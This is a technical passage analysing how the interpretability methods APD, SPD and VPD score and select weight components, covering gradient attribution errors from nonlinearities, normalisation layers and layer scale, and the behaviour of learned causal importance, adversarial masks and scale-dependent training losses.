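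Smooth activation functions such as GELU are not homogeneous, so the attribution totals on either side of them differ. For example, a single GELU unit with an input of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 outputs 0.84, and ablating either its incoming or its outgoing weight changes the output by 0.84. The outgoing weight's attribution is also 0.84, but the incoming weight's is 1.08, about 29% too high. With an input of −1, the true effect of either weight is −0.16, but the incoming weight's attribution is +0.08, which is half the size and has the wrong sign. GELU can therefore make the scores in the layer before it either too large or too small in magnitude.

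### Components that span several layers

The component (4, 0.1) scored too high earlier because it contained weights from two layers that feed into each other. This error can change which components APD selects. Add a direct path to the first network, so that $f = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + w_3 x$ with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$, $w_3 = 8$ and $x = 1$. The output is $6 + 8 = 14$. Let one component contain both $w_1$ and $w_2$, and another contain $w_3$:

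| Component | Score | Effect of ablation | Output if APD keeps only this component |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| $w_3$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With $k = 1$, APD keeps the two-layer component and leaves an error of 8, whereas keeping the other component would leave an error of 6. The two-layer component's score includes the path through $w_1$ and $w_2$ once for each layer, although ablation can only remove that path once. Unequal gradients don't cause this, since changing the weights to $w_1 = 20$ and $w_2 = 0.3$ gives the same scores of 12 and 8.

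A component that contains an entire path through $m$ matrices gets a score of $m$ times the path's contribution. The error shrinks quickly as the component's share of the path falls. If a component contains 10% of the path's weight in each of two layers, its score is 20% of the path's contribution, and ablating it removes 19%. If it contains half of the weight in each layer, its score is 100%, and ablating it removes 75%. The error is therefore largest for a component that contains a mechanism from beginning to end, which is the kind of component APD is designed to find.

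The effect depends on the number of matrices in series. If two layers contribute to the output independently and one component contains both contributions, the component's score is the sum of two separate effects and is correct.

Double counting does no harm if it affects all components equally. In the toy network with one MLP, a correct component contains one feature's share of both the input matrix and the output matrix. Its score for the feature in the example above would be about 1.2 when the true effect is about 0.6, but the same factor of two applies to the other 99 features, so the ranking doesn't change. The toy model of superposition uses a single matrix twice, the second time transposed, and its gradient adds up both uses, which again affects every component equally. In Braun and colleagues' network with two MLPs, the double counting is less uniform, because a feature's signal can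 pass through one MLP or both in turn, and so through two or four of the decomposed matrices.

APD's simplicity penalty has the opposite effect, because a mechanism that spans several layers can have a higher total rank than an equivalent one in a single layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may make multi-layer components harder for APD to recover. Selection therefore favors these components while the penalty works against them, and the formula alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

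Integrated gradients would remove the double counting. As the component containing $w_1$ and $w_2$ is scaled down to zero, its score falls linearly from 12 to 0, which averages to the correct value of 6. A single gradient measured with the component half ablated gives the same answer for two matrices in series, but it would give only half of the true effect for four, so longer paths need gradients measured at more points.

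### Weights in front of a normalisation layer

Normalisation layers cause the opposite error, a score of zero for weights that matter. They rescale activations to a standard size, which helps to keep training stable. RMSNorm, a common type in language models, divides each activation by the root mean square of the whole vector:

$$N(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}},$$

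where $d$ is the number of activations and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Most versions also multiply the result by learned factors, which make no difference here.)

Suppose that a weight matrix $W$ feeds directly into such a layer. Doubling $W$ doubles $h$, and the normalisation layer cancels the change. The output is then homogeneous of degree zero in $W$, and Euler's theorem gives a total of zero:

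$$\Big\langle W, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial W}\Big\rangle = 0.$$

When a weight matrix feeds into a normalisation layer, a component that contains the whole matrix scores zero on every input, even though removing it leaves the layer with nothing to pass on. The score is zero because the matrix's gradients are at right angles to its weights. The gradients need not be small, and *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that halving the weights doubles them.

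A small example shows what happens to the pieces of such a matrix. Let the matrix produce the activations (3, 4), and let the output be the first activation after RMSNorm, which is $3/3.54 = 0.85$. One component writes the 3 and another writes the 4:

| Component | Gradient attribution | True effect | Attribution with the divisor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 3 to the first unit | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
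| Writes 4 to the second unit | −0.54 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Whole matrix | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The second component has a negative effect because it enlarges the divisor. Each piece has a score of reasonable size on its own, but the two scores cancel exactly if one component contains both pieces. APD would therefore tend to select pieces of the matrix rather than the whole. This is a serious fault in Braun and colleagues' example of a layer that applies one linear map. The ideal component there contains the whole map, so it scores zero if a normalisation layer follows directly.

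The constant $\epsilon$ makes the score slightly larger than zero. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) studied a related score for activations, gradient times input, in LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before dividing. They proved that the total score before the layer equals the total after it times $1 - \mathrm{Var}/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var})$, where Var is the variance of the activations. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about 1/100,000 of the total remains.

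Their remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant when computing gradients, which needs only a small change to the code. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching does the same, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to study circuits. In APD, this would give the whole matrix in the table its correct score, but it would also reduce the second piece's score to zero, because that piece affects the output only through the divisor. This new error is probably less harmful than the original one if most mechanisms act on the output directly.

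The cancellation for a single matrix is exact only if nothing else is added to the activations before the normalisation layer. This condition often holds for batch normalisation, which many image networks place directly after a layer's weights. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron separately over a batch of inputs, so the products of weight and gradient sum to zero over each neuron's incoming weights, as Tanaka and colleagues show.

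Most recent language models use a different arrangement, called pre-norm, in which each block reads a normalised copy of a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to the original. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes that scaling one weight matrix leaves the loss of such a network unchanged, but calls this a strong idealisation and lists residual connections among the features that break it. Doubling one block's output changes its proportion in the stream, and normalisation does not undo that.

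An exact result does hold for all the matrices that write to the stream taken together. Let $r_0$ be the stream after the embedding, which turns the input text into vectors. Let $O_k$ be the matrix with which block $k$ writes, $\phi_k$ the rest of that block, and $U$ the unembedding, which turns the final stream into outputs. Then

$$r_k = r_{k-1} + O_k\,\phi_k\big(N(r_{k-1})\big), \qquad f = U\,N(r_K).$$

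Now multiply $r_0$ and every $O_k$ by the same positive number $t$. The first block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so $\phi_1$ does not change, and the block's output grows by the factor $t$ along with the stream. The same happens at every later block. The final stream is $t$ times as large, and the last normalisation removes the factor. The output does not depend on $t$, so, leaving aside $\epsilon$,

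$$\Big\langle r_0, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial r_0}\Big\rangle + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big\langle O_k, \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial O_k}\Big\rangle = 0.$$

Any positive attribution in one writing matrix must be offset by negative attribution in another or in the embedding. The unembedding's attributions total $f_o(x)$, because the output depends on it linearly. The table above also describes the smallest such case, in which the embedding writes 3 to one direction and a single block writes 4 to another. A component that accounts for most of what the network writes to the stream on some input would score far less than its true effect. One that writes a small part of it would be underestimated much less, since removing it hardly changes the divisor.

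Normalisation can even make gradients more equal while distorting the scores. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* reports that, with an RMSNorm at the end of a ReLU network, the size of each layer's gradient no longer depends on the size of the other layers' weights.

The toy networks that Braun and colleagues decomposed with APD have no normalisation layers, so their results give no information about this problem. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD uses RMSNorm, but VPD doesn't select subcomponents by gradient attribution. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient attributions afterwards, to graph how subcomponents influence one another. In the graphs that summarise a whole dataset, they divide each attribution by the typical activation of the subcomponent it points to, which makes strengths comparable across scales but cannot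 restore attributions that have already cancelled in a normalisation layer.

### Layers cut into many pieces

Even without normalisation layers, components in different layers can have different scores when the layers' total scores are equal. Suppose that two linear layers in a chain produce an output of 6, so the scores in each layer add up to 6. On some input, the first layer uses two components that contribute equally, so each scores 3. The second uses six that contribute equally, so each scores 1. If only the two highest-scoring components across both layers are kept, both come from the first layer. This removes every component of the second layer, so the output is zero.

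These scores are exact, since ablating one component of the first layer changes the output by 3 and ablating one of the second changes it by 1. Scoring components by actually ablating them one at a time, instead of using gradients, would therefore lead to the same choice. The problem is that components are ranked individually when the network needs some from each layer.

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. Tanaka and colleagues studied scores based on gradient times weight, which match APD's attributions if every component is a single weight. The scores in each layer of a simple network add up to the same total, so the average score in a layer is inversely proportional to its number of weights. They confirmed the pattern in VGG-19, an image network, for two existing pruning methods whose scores are closely related to gradient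 times weight. Both methods removed weights mostly from the largest layers, and at high compression they removed every weight in one layer while other layers still had weights that could be removed. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse, and it makes the network impossible to train.

SynFlow uses only positive scores and recalculates them after each of many small rounds of pruning. As a large layer shrinks, each remaining weight gets a larger share of the total score, which keeps the layer from being pruned entirely. APD does not recalculate scores in this way when it selects components for an input.

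Unlike pruning, however, APD can change its components during training. If several components in a layer are regularly active together, APD can merge them into one component with a higher score. In layers where each input needs many components, this could also lead it to merge some that should stay separate. The number needed can vary widely between layers. VPD's decomposition of a four-layer language model uses an average of about 19 subcomponents at each position in the text in the second layer and 92 in the fourth. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of the second layer is flawed, but the first and third layers, at 45 and 50, also use only about half as many as the fourth. If gradient attributions had selected these subcomponents and the layers had equal totals, the average score in the fourth layer would have been about half that in the first or third.

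## Learned causal importance in SPD and VPD

SPD and VPD replace APD's ranking with a learned prediction of how much of each subcomponent must be kept on each input. Neither method fixes the number of subcomponents kept, so those in a layer that requires few cannot displace all those in a layer that requires many.

### Causal importance and the losses that set it

Bushnaq and colleagues call the predicted number causal importance in the SPD paper and write it $g_c(x)$ for subcomponent $c$ on input $x$. In this section, $g$ means causal importance, not a gradient. If $g_c(x) = 0$, one can remove all or part of the subcomponent, together with any other unimportant ones, without changing the output. If $g_c(x) = 1$, the whole subcomponent has to stay. A value of 0.95 means that one can remove up to 5% of it.

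To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask that lies between $g_c$ and 1:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform on } [0,1], \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top.$$

For example, if $g_c = 0.2$ and $r_c = 0.5$, the mask is 0.6. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1.

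Two losses pull $g$ in opposite directions. The reconstruction loss, $D\big(f(x, W'), f(x, W)\big)$, measures how far the masked network's output is from the target network's. The importance-minimality loss, $\beta \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, penalizes every importance above zero. Without this penalty, the easiest solution would be to set every importance to 1, so that the masks never removed anything. The researcher chooses $\beta$ and $p$. A faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, as in APD.

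### One training step

A single step of SPD goes as follows.

1. Run the target network on a batch of inputs. Record its outputs and the activations $a$ that enter each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent, compute the dot product $V_c \cdot a$ and feed this one number to the subcomponent's own gate, a tiny network with one hidden layer. Clamp the gate's output to the range from 0 to 1 to get $g_c$.
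3. Draw the random numbers $r_c$, build the masked matrices and run the batch through them. Compare the outputs with those from the first run.
4. Repeat the comparison with only one matrix masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
5. Add up all the losses, run one backward pass, and update the vectors $U$ and $V$ and the gates together.

For the toy network with one MLP, which has two decomposed matrices, this takes four forward passes and one backward pass. APD needs 100 backward passes on the same network just to score its components.

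The clamp in the second step is also flat outside its range, where a gate would stop learning. SPD therefore gives it a slope of 0.01 there. Below zero, this slope produced slightly negative masks, which Bushnaq and colleagues later found caused instability. VPD keeps these masks at zero and applies the slope only in the backward pass.

An SPD gate also receives only one of the two factors in APD's score for a rank-one piece. It gets $V_c \cdot a$ but not the output's sensitivity, so it cannot determine whether later layers will use what the subcomponent writes on a particular input. In a language model, for example, Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to find a subcomponent that responds strongly to most forms of linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". An SPD gate would have to assign it the same importance whenever $V_c \cdot a$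 is the same, regardless of the preceding word.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the gates a small attention network so that they can use information from other positions in the text. VPD replaces the separate gates with a single eight-layer transformer, which takes as input the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices at every position and predicts all the importances at once.

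### Where gradients remain

SPD does not use a gradient score because the quantity of interest is the effect of ablation, and the method can train on that effect directly. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the learned estimate to be better even than fairly sophisticated attribution methods such as integrated gradients. But the gates still learn by gradient descent, and the gradient they receive looks familiar. By the chain rule, the derivative of the reconstruction loss with respect to a mask is

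$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial m_c} = U_c^\top \frac{\partial D}{\partial W'}\, V_c .$$

Like APD's score, this is the inner product of a gradient with a subcomponent, but the gradient is of the loss rather than the output, and SPD evaluates it at the partly ablated weights $W'$. At the original weights, the loss is at its minimum of zero, so the derivative is zero for every subcomponent. The gates can therefore learn only from ablations of finite size.

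This derivative does not depend on layer scale. In the two-weight network with $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, halving either weight takes the output from 1 to 0.5. With squared error, the loss gradient is −0.1 for $w_1$ when $w_1$ is halved and −10 for $w_2$ when $w_2$ is halved. Multiplying each gradient by the size of its component, 10 or 0.1, gives −1 in both cases. The same cancellation keeps every mask derivative unchanged under a function-preserving rescaling. It does not extend to the updates to $U$ and $V$, because the gradient for $U_c$, $m_c\,(\partial D/\partial W')V_c$, lacks the factor $U_c$ needed to cancel the scale.

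Finite ablations also fix cases in which APD's score is zero or nearly zero. In the earlier ReLU example, a unit stays off because one component adds 2 to its input and another subtracts 3. If both components start with an importance of 0, their masks vary independently between 0 and 1, and the unit switches on in a third of all draws. The reconstruction loss raises the importance of the second component. Once its importance reaches 2/3, that component always subtracts at least 2, so the unit stays off and the first component's importance can stay at 0.

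Consider the earlier network with the outputs $\sigma(10)$ and $\sigma(1)$. With squared error, $p = 1$ and $\beta = 0.003$, the expected SPD loss is lowest when the importances are about 0.30 and 0.89, so both components stay in use. The first has the larger effect but gets the smaller importance because most of its weight is superfluous, since cutting the weight from 10 to 3 still leaves an output of 0.95. Causal importance measures how far one can ablate a subcomponent, so it doesn't reliably rank subcomponents by effect.

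*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs, but attends equally to every position. Zero importance for those subcomponents therefore means that uniform attention is good enough, and the head itself may still matter.

### How large an effect has to be

A model with a single subcomponent shows where the two losses balance. Suppose that removing the whole subcomponent changes the output by $s$, and that removing a fraction of it changes the output by that fraction of $s$. With a mask $m$, the squared error is $(1-m)^2 s^2 = (1-g)^2(1-r)^2 s^2$. The average of $(1-r)^2$ over random $r$ is 1/3. Leaving out the layerwise comparison and taking $p = 1$, the expected loss is

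$$\frac{s^2(1-g)^2}{3} + \beta g .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g = 1 - \frac{3\beta}{2s^2},$$

or $g = 0$ if $s^2$ is at most $1.5\beta$. Subcomponents with a smaller effect than this are cheaper to treat as idle. For their smallest toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues used $p = 1$ and $\beta = 0.003$, which puts the cut-off at $s^2 = 0.0045$, or an effect of about 0.067.

They used $p = 2$ in their larger networks. The same calculation gives $g = s^2/(s^2 + 3\beta)$, which is zero only when $s$ is zero. The table compares the two penalties at $\beta = 0.003$.

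| Effect of full ablation, $s$ | $s^2$ | $g$ with $p = 1$ | $g$ with $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.095 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.067 | 0.0045 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.09 |

With $p = 2$, the importances of weak subcomponents shrink gradually, so any count of active subcomponents depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. The formulas are also consistent with a warning sign that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, in which even necessary subcomponents have importances well below 1 when $\beta$ is too high.

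VPD starts with $p = 2$ and lowers it steadily to 0.4 during training. In the one-subcomponent model, $p = 0.4$ brings back the cut-off and makes it more abrupt. The best value of $g$ jumps from 0 to about 0.75 when $s^2$ reaches roughly $2.85\beta$. This agrees with what Bushnaq and colleagues observed, that VPD's importances are largely all or nothing. A penalty with $p$ below 1 can also leave importances stuck at zero, because a small increase from zero always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the loss. Starting at $p = 2$ probably helps useful subcomponents get away from zero before $p$ falls below 1.

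None of these formulas contains a layer's gradients or weights. The quantity $s$ is a change in the network's final output, so the same cut-off applies to a subcomponent in the first layer and one in the last.

Mechanisms that need many subcomponents are at a disadvantage, though. Suppose that ten subcomponents in one matrix each contribute a tenth of a total effect $s$. Random masks remove parts of all ten together, so the loss reflects their joint effect, but the penalty sums ten importances. With $p = 1$, the cut-off on $s^2$ for the group rises from $1.5\beta$ to about $19\beta$. At $\beta = 0.003$, the total effect has to exceed 0.24 instead of 0.067. A strong mechanism easily exceeds this, so in the example with two linear layers and an output of 6, all six subcomponents of the second layer would stay. A weak mechanism might be kept in a layer where it takes one subcomponent and dropped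 in a layer where it takes ten. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that the importance penalty favours mechanisms confined to a single layer.

### The units of the output

The cut-off depends on how $D$ measures a change in the output. With squared error, halving the unit of the outputs doubles $s$ and quadruples $s^2$, so $\beta$ must also quadruple to keep the cut-off unchanged. Outputs with large numerical values also count for more than those with small values, as in APD's score.

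With mean squared error, learned importance also depends on the number of outputs. In the toy network with 100 outputs, the MLP contributed about 0.6 to the output that matched the active input. Removing this contribution increases the error by $0.6^2/100 = 0.0036$, which would be just below the cut-off if $\beta$ were 0.003 and $p$ were 1. Bushnaq and colleagues used $\beta = 0.00001$ and $p = 2$ for this network, and the simple model then gives an importance of 0.99.

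For language models, SPD and VPD use the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It has no units, and it is zero for changes that don't affect the predicted probabilities. For example, a model might choose between two words based on the difference between their scores. If the difference is 0, each word has a probability of 50%, and lowering one word's score by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.12. If the difference is 10, the favoured word has a probability of nearly 100%, and lowering its score by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00003, about 3,700 times less. Removing the whole difference gives 0.69.

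So KL divergence is insensitive to small changes in a confident prediction but increases when the model no longer makes that prediction. Subcomponents that only make a confident model more confident will therefore tend to have low importances. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain what the model predicts. The effect varies between inputs, but it doesn't favor any layer because of its gradients, since all layers affect the same final distribution.

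### Adversarial masks

Random masks test the typical damage from ablation, which can be far below the worst case. Suppose a hundred subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input. Half add 0.01 to the output and the other half subtract 0.01. A random mask removes some of each, so the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.03. Removing all fifty positive contributions and keeping the negative ones moves it by 0.5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

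VPD looks for such combinations by gradient ascent on the reconstruction loss, adjusting the numbers $r_c$ while keeping each between 0 and 1. The derivative for $r_c$ is $(1 - g_c)$ times the mask derivative given above, so the search cannot change the mask of a subcomponent with an importance of 1, but it can set the mask anywhere between 0 and 1 when the importance is 0. Training then reduces the loss at the masks the search found, by raising importances or changing the subcomponents.

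VPD runs its gradient-based mask search with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. So if one layer's mask derivatives were consistently ten times smaller than another's, its masks would still move about as fast. Adam compensates less well when a derivative is tiny only on certain inputs, for example because a softmax has saturated there. The running average then reflects the larger derivatives from other inputs, so the search can miss a damaging mask.

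Requiring robustness to every possible mask would be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues note that networks can store more circuits than they have neurons, and that the idle circuits add a little random interference to the output. The hundred subcomponents above could be such idle circuits. An unrestricted search over masks could always select the interference that points in one direction, which would force the method to label all of these circuits important.

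Both training and evaluation therefore make it hard for the search to fit its masks to a single text. During training, each slot in the batch keeps its own set of $r_c$ from one batch to the next, while the text in the slot changes. The search adjusts these values three times per batch. During evaluation, it starts over on each batch and has to find one set of values that damages the model's output on all the texts at once.

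VPD's decomposition of the language model withstands a short search but not a long one. The KL divergence from the original model is about 0.24 with random masks, 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can completely change what the model predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that robustness can be improved, but they do not know how much a decomposition needs.

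An experiment on a single sentence shows what the search adds. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set that preserves this prediction. They tried three ways of masking while they optimised the importances:

| Masks used to find the set | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" under adversarial masks |
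|---|---|---|
| Equal to the importances | 6 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 0.443 |

The set of six does very well on the gentler tests, giving "her" a probability of 0.895 when the masks equal the importances and 0.969 with random masks, both higher than in the original model. But it leaves out most of the subcomponents that can affect the prediction. This is only one prompt, but it is relevant to a difference between the methods. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* adds a training loss with the masks set exactly to the importances, because this gives a less noisy signal and helps training converge. VPD omits that loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on it makes reconstruction almost perfect without capturing more of what the target network computes.

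### Gradients after training

After training, the subcomponents still have to be grouped into larger components and connected into circuits. Gradients could be used for either task.

VPD uses causal importance to group subcomponents. It counts how often two subcomponents are important at the same position in a text and merges groups when doing so shortens the description in bits, a rule similar to APD's. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tested an alternative that compares subcomponents through the output's gradients. Gradients were predicted to recover the known mechanisms better, but they did worse.

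For circuits, VPD does use gradients. Its attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt. Write $a_c = V_c \cdot a$ for the activation of subcomponent $c$. The attribution from a source $c'$ to a target $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\, g_{c'} .$$

The asterisk means that the backward pass blocks gradients through all other subcomponents, so the derivative measures only direct influence. The factor $g_{c'}$ removes sources that are idle on the prompt.

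The attribution depends on how the target is scaled, but not on how the source is scaled. If the derivative is 1.5, the source's activation is 2 and its importance is 1, the attribution is 3. Doubling the source's $V$ and halving its $U$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged. Its activation becomes 4 and the derivative becomes 0.75, so the attribution is still 3. Doing the same to the target doubles $a_c$ and raises the attribution to 6, even though the network is unchanged.

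In their dataset-wide graphs, Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the target's typical activation, which doubles too. They also divide by the source's total importance over the dataset, so that a source doesn't get a high attribution just for being important often. They describe no such correction for the graphs of single prompts. In those graphs, an edge of 6 into one subcomponent can't be compared directly with an edge of 3 into another, but edges into the same subcomponent can be compared because they share the same arbitrary factor. The published case studies mostly rely on comparisons of this kind. They start at the predicted word, find the subcomponents with the largest attributions to it, and then repeat the search one stage further back.

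The more serious limitation is that these gradients are local. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that when the softmax in an attention head has saturated, attributions through it tend to underestimate the effect of ablating the source. APD's score has the same weakness, but it matters less here because ablation tests determine which subcomponents appear in the graph, and gradients determine only the strength of the edges between them. A missing or faint edge is therefore weak evidence that two subcomponents don't interact.

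Ablations support some of the strong edges. Removing the subcomponent with the largest attribution to "her" changed the model's top prediction to "his". In another prompt, `< u , v >`, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one of the two subcomponents with the largest attributions reduced this to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. These checks would not reveal a subcomponent whose influence the gradients had underestimated, because the researchers ablated only the subcomponents with the largest attributions.

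## Weight scale in the training losses, and the normalisations adopted

A function-preserving rescaling leaves all of APD's attributions unchanged, but it changes three of APD's training losses, because these measure weights or hidden activations directly. SPD and VPD each have one such loss. None of the three methods weights each layer separately to correct for this.

### Errors in the weights

The faithfulness loss adds up the squared differences between the target network's weights and the summed components. Take the network with weights 2 and 3 again, and its rescaled version with weights 20 and 0.3. Suppose the components get each weight wrong by 10%:

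| Weights | Loss from first weight | Loss from second weight | Change in output from either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 20 and 0.3 | 4 | 0.0009 | 0.6 |

All four errors are equally harmful, since each changes the output of 6 by 10%. But in the rescaled network, the first error adds about 4,400 times as much to the loss as the second.

A small error in a weight changes the output by the error times the gradient, so the faithfulness loss penalises a given change in the output least in the layer with the largest gradients. In the rescaled network, an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss in either layer, but it changes the output by 0.03 in the first layer, where the gradient is 0.3, and by 2 in the second, where the gradient is 20.

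If the components sum exactly to the weights, the loss is zero at every scale. The imbalance matters only when another loss pulls the sum away from the weights.

Averaging divides every squared error by the same number, so it changes the size of the loss relative to the other losses, but not how much one layer counts relative to another. Braun and colleagues write APD's loss as a mean over the weights in one place and as a sum in another. The SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues divides the sum by the total number of parameters, and VPD divides it by the number of decomposed parameters. For the toy network with one MLP, which has 100,000 decomposed weights, the sum is 100,000 times the mean.

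One could instead divide each matrix's squared error by the squared size of that matrix. Each of the four errors in the table would then add 0.01 to the loss. This would correct for rescaling whole layers, but not for rescaling single neurons within a layer.

### The simplicity penalty and shrinkage

APD's ideal measure of simplicity is the rank of a component's matrices, which is the number of nonzero singular values each matrix has. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Rank does not depend on scale, so multiplying a matrix by ten leaves its rank unchanged. But rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Braun and colleagues replace it with a quantity based on the singular values.

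For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the Schatten norm is

$$\lVert M \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_m \lambda_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

APD penalises the sum inside the brackets, for every matrix of every selected component:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c(x) \sum_{l}\sum_m \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}.$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 if APD selects component $c$ on the input $x$, and 0 otherwise. To avoid computing singular values at every step, APD stores each matrix as a sum of outer products of vectors $U$ and $V$, and uses the length of $U$ times the length of $V$ in place of each singular value.

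As $p$ approaches zero, every non-zero singular value contributes 1 and the penalty becomes the rank. Braun and colleagues used $p = 0.9$ or $p = 1$, where the penalty depends strongly on the size of the singular values. A single weight has one singular value, its absolute value. With $p = 0.9$, the weights 2 and 3 have penalties of 1.87 and 2.69, while 20 and 0.3 have penalties of 14.8 and 0.34. Multiplying one weight by ten and dividing the other by ten therefore has the same effect as making the penalty's coefficient 7.9 times larger in one layer and 7.9 times smaller in the other. That could be important, because Braun and colleagues found that the loss coefficients significantly influence what APD recovers. They set the coefficient of this penalty between 0.7 and 20, depending on the network. At $p = 0.1$, the factor of 7.9 would be only 1.26.

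The penalty also rewards a component for getting smaller when its rank stays the same. Suppose one component contains a positive weight $w$ and is active on every input. Let $P$ be the component's value for that weight and $\alpha$ the penalty's coefficient. With $p = 1$, the faithfulness and simplicity losses together are

$$(w - P)^2 + \alpha P,$$

which is lowest at $P = w - \alpha/2$, or at zero if $w$ is below $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, every weight loses 0.05. That is 2.5% of a weight of 2 and 1.7% of a weight of 3, but 0.25% of a weight of 20 and 17% of a weight of 0.3. The output falls from 6 to 5.75 in the original network and to 4.99 in the rescaled one.

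However, APD also trains the selected components to reproduce the output. Adding the squared error in the output to the two losses above gives these results:

| Target weights | Component's weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2.004 and 2.986 | 5.98 |
| 20 and 0.3 | 19.95 and 0.301 | 5.997 |

Almost all of the damage disappears. An error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the gradient, so the reconstruction loss penalises errors most strongly in the second layer of the rescaled network, where the faithfulness loss is weakest. A strong reconstruction loss can make up for much of the imbalance in the other two losses, but only for the components that APD selects.

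APD's components came out too small in experiments, but this is not evidence that layer scale had an effect. The toy model of superposition uses the same matrix for both steps, so it has no separate layers to compare. Braun and colleagues suspect that its components shrink because interference between features forces a compromise between reconstruction and simplicity. In the network with one MLP, they attribute much of the shrinkage to batch top-k, which sometimes spreads one calculation over several components.

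Shrinkage can still spoil a decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that once correctly oriented components shrink, they no longer add up to the target weights, so other components have to make up the difference. SPD avoids this problem because its penalty acts on causal importances rather than on the size of the weights.

### Hidden activations

The third scale-dependent loss in APD applies to hidden activations after the nonlinearity. Braun and colleagues used it only for the networks with MLPs, with a coefficient of 1.

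In the two-weight network, the hidden activation is 2 before the rescaling and 20 after it. A 10% error in it adds 0.04 to the loss before the rescaling and 4 after, although the second weight turns both errors into the same change in the output. Layers with larger activations therefore get more of the training signal, and in a network with two MLPs, the one with larger activations would dominate this loss whether or not it contributes more to the output.

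SPD and the main version of VPD compare only final outputs, so they do not need to weight errors in one layer's activations against errors in another's.

### What each method normalises

The table summarises how the three methods treat scale.

| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights | Sum or mean of squares | Mean of squares | Mean of squares |
| Penalty on component size | Schatten penalty | None | None |
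| Components in use | Attribution, root mean square over outputs | Causal importance, one coefficient for all layers | Causal importance, two coefficients for all layers |
| Input to the importance networks | None needed | Raw $V_c \cdot a$ | Activations scaled to a root mean square of 1 |
| Reconstruction | Final output, plus hidden activations in MLP networks | Final output, with all matrices masked or one at a time | Final output, with random subsets of matrices masked |
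| Lengths of $U$ and $V$ | $U$ set to length 1 in one network | Free | Free |
| Separate weighting for each layer | No | No | No |

APD normalises $U$ only in the toy network with one MLP. Setting $U$ to length 1 after every training step removes the ambiguity in how the matrix's size is divided between $U$ and $V$. All of that size is then in $V$, so a layer with large weights still has large components. Braun and colleagues expect that other settings would have worked equally well without this normalisation.

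SPD has a similar ambiguity in its importance networks. Each gate receives the raw number $V_c \cdot a$, which grows tenfold if either the activations or $V_c$ are scaled up by ten, even if $U_c$ shrinks to compensate for the change in $V_c$. A gate can learn to divide its input by ten, so rescaling doesn't limit what it can predict, but it changes the gate's starting point and could make learning easier in some layers than in others.

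SPD's second reconstruction loss masks one matrix at a time and averages the results over the decomposed matrices. Each matrix's term therefore has the same coefficient, whatever the matrix's scale. This coefficient falls as the network gets deeper, from 1/2 with two matrices to 1/6 with six, while the importance penalty on each subcomponent stays the same. The balance between reconstruction and sparsity can therefore differ between networks, but not between the layers of one network.

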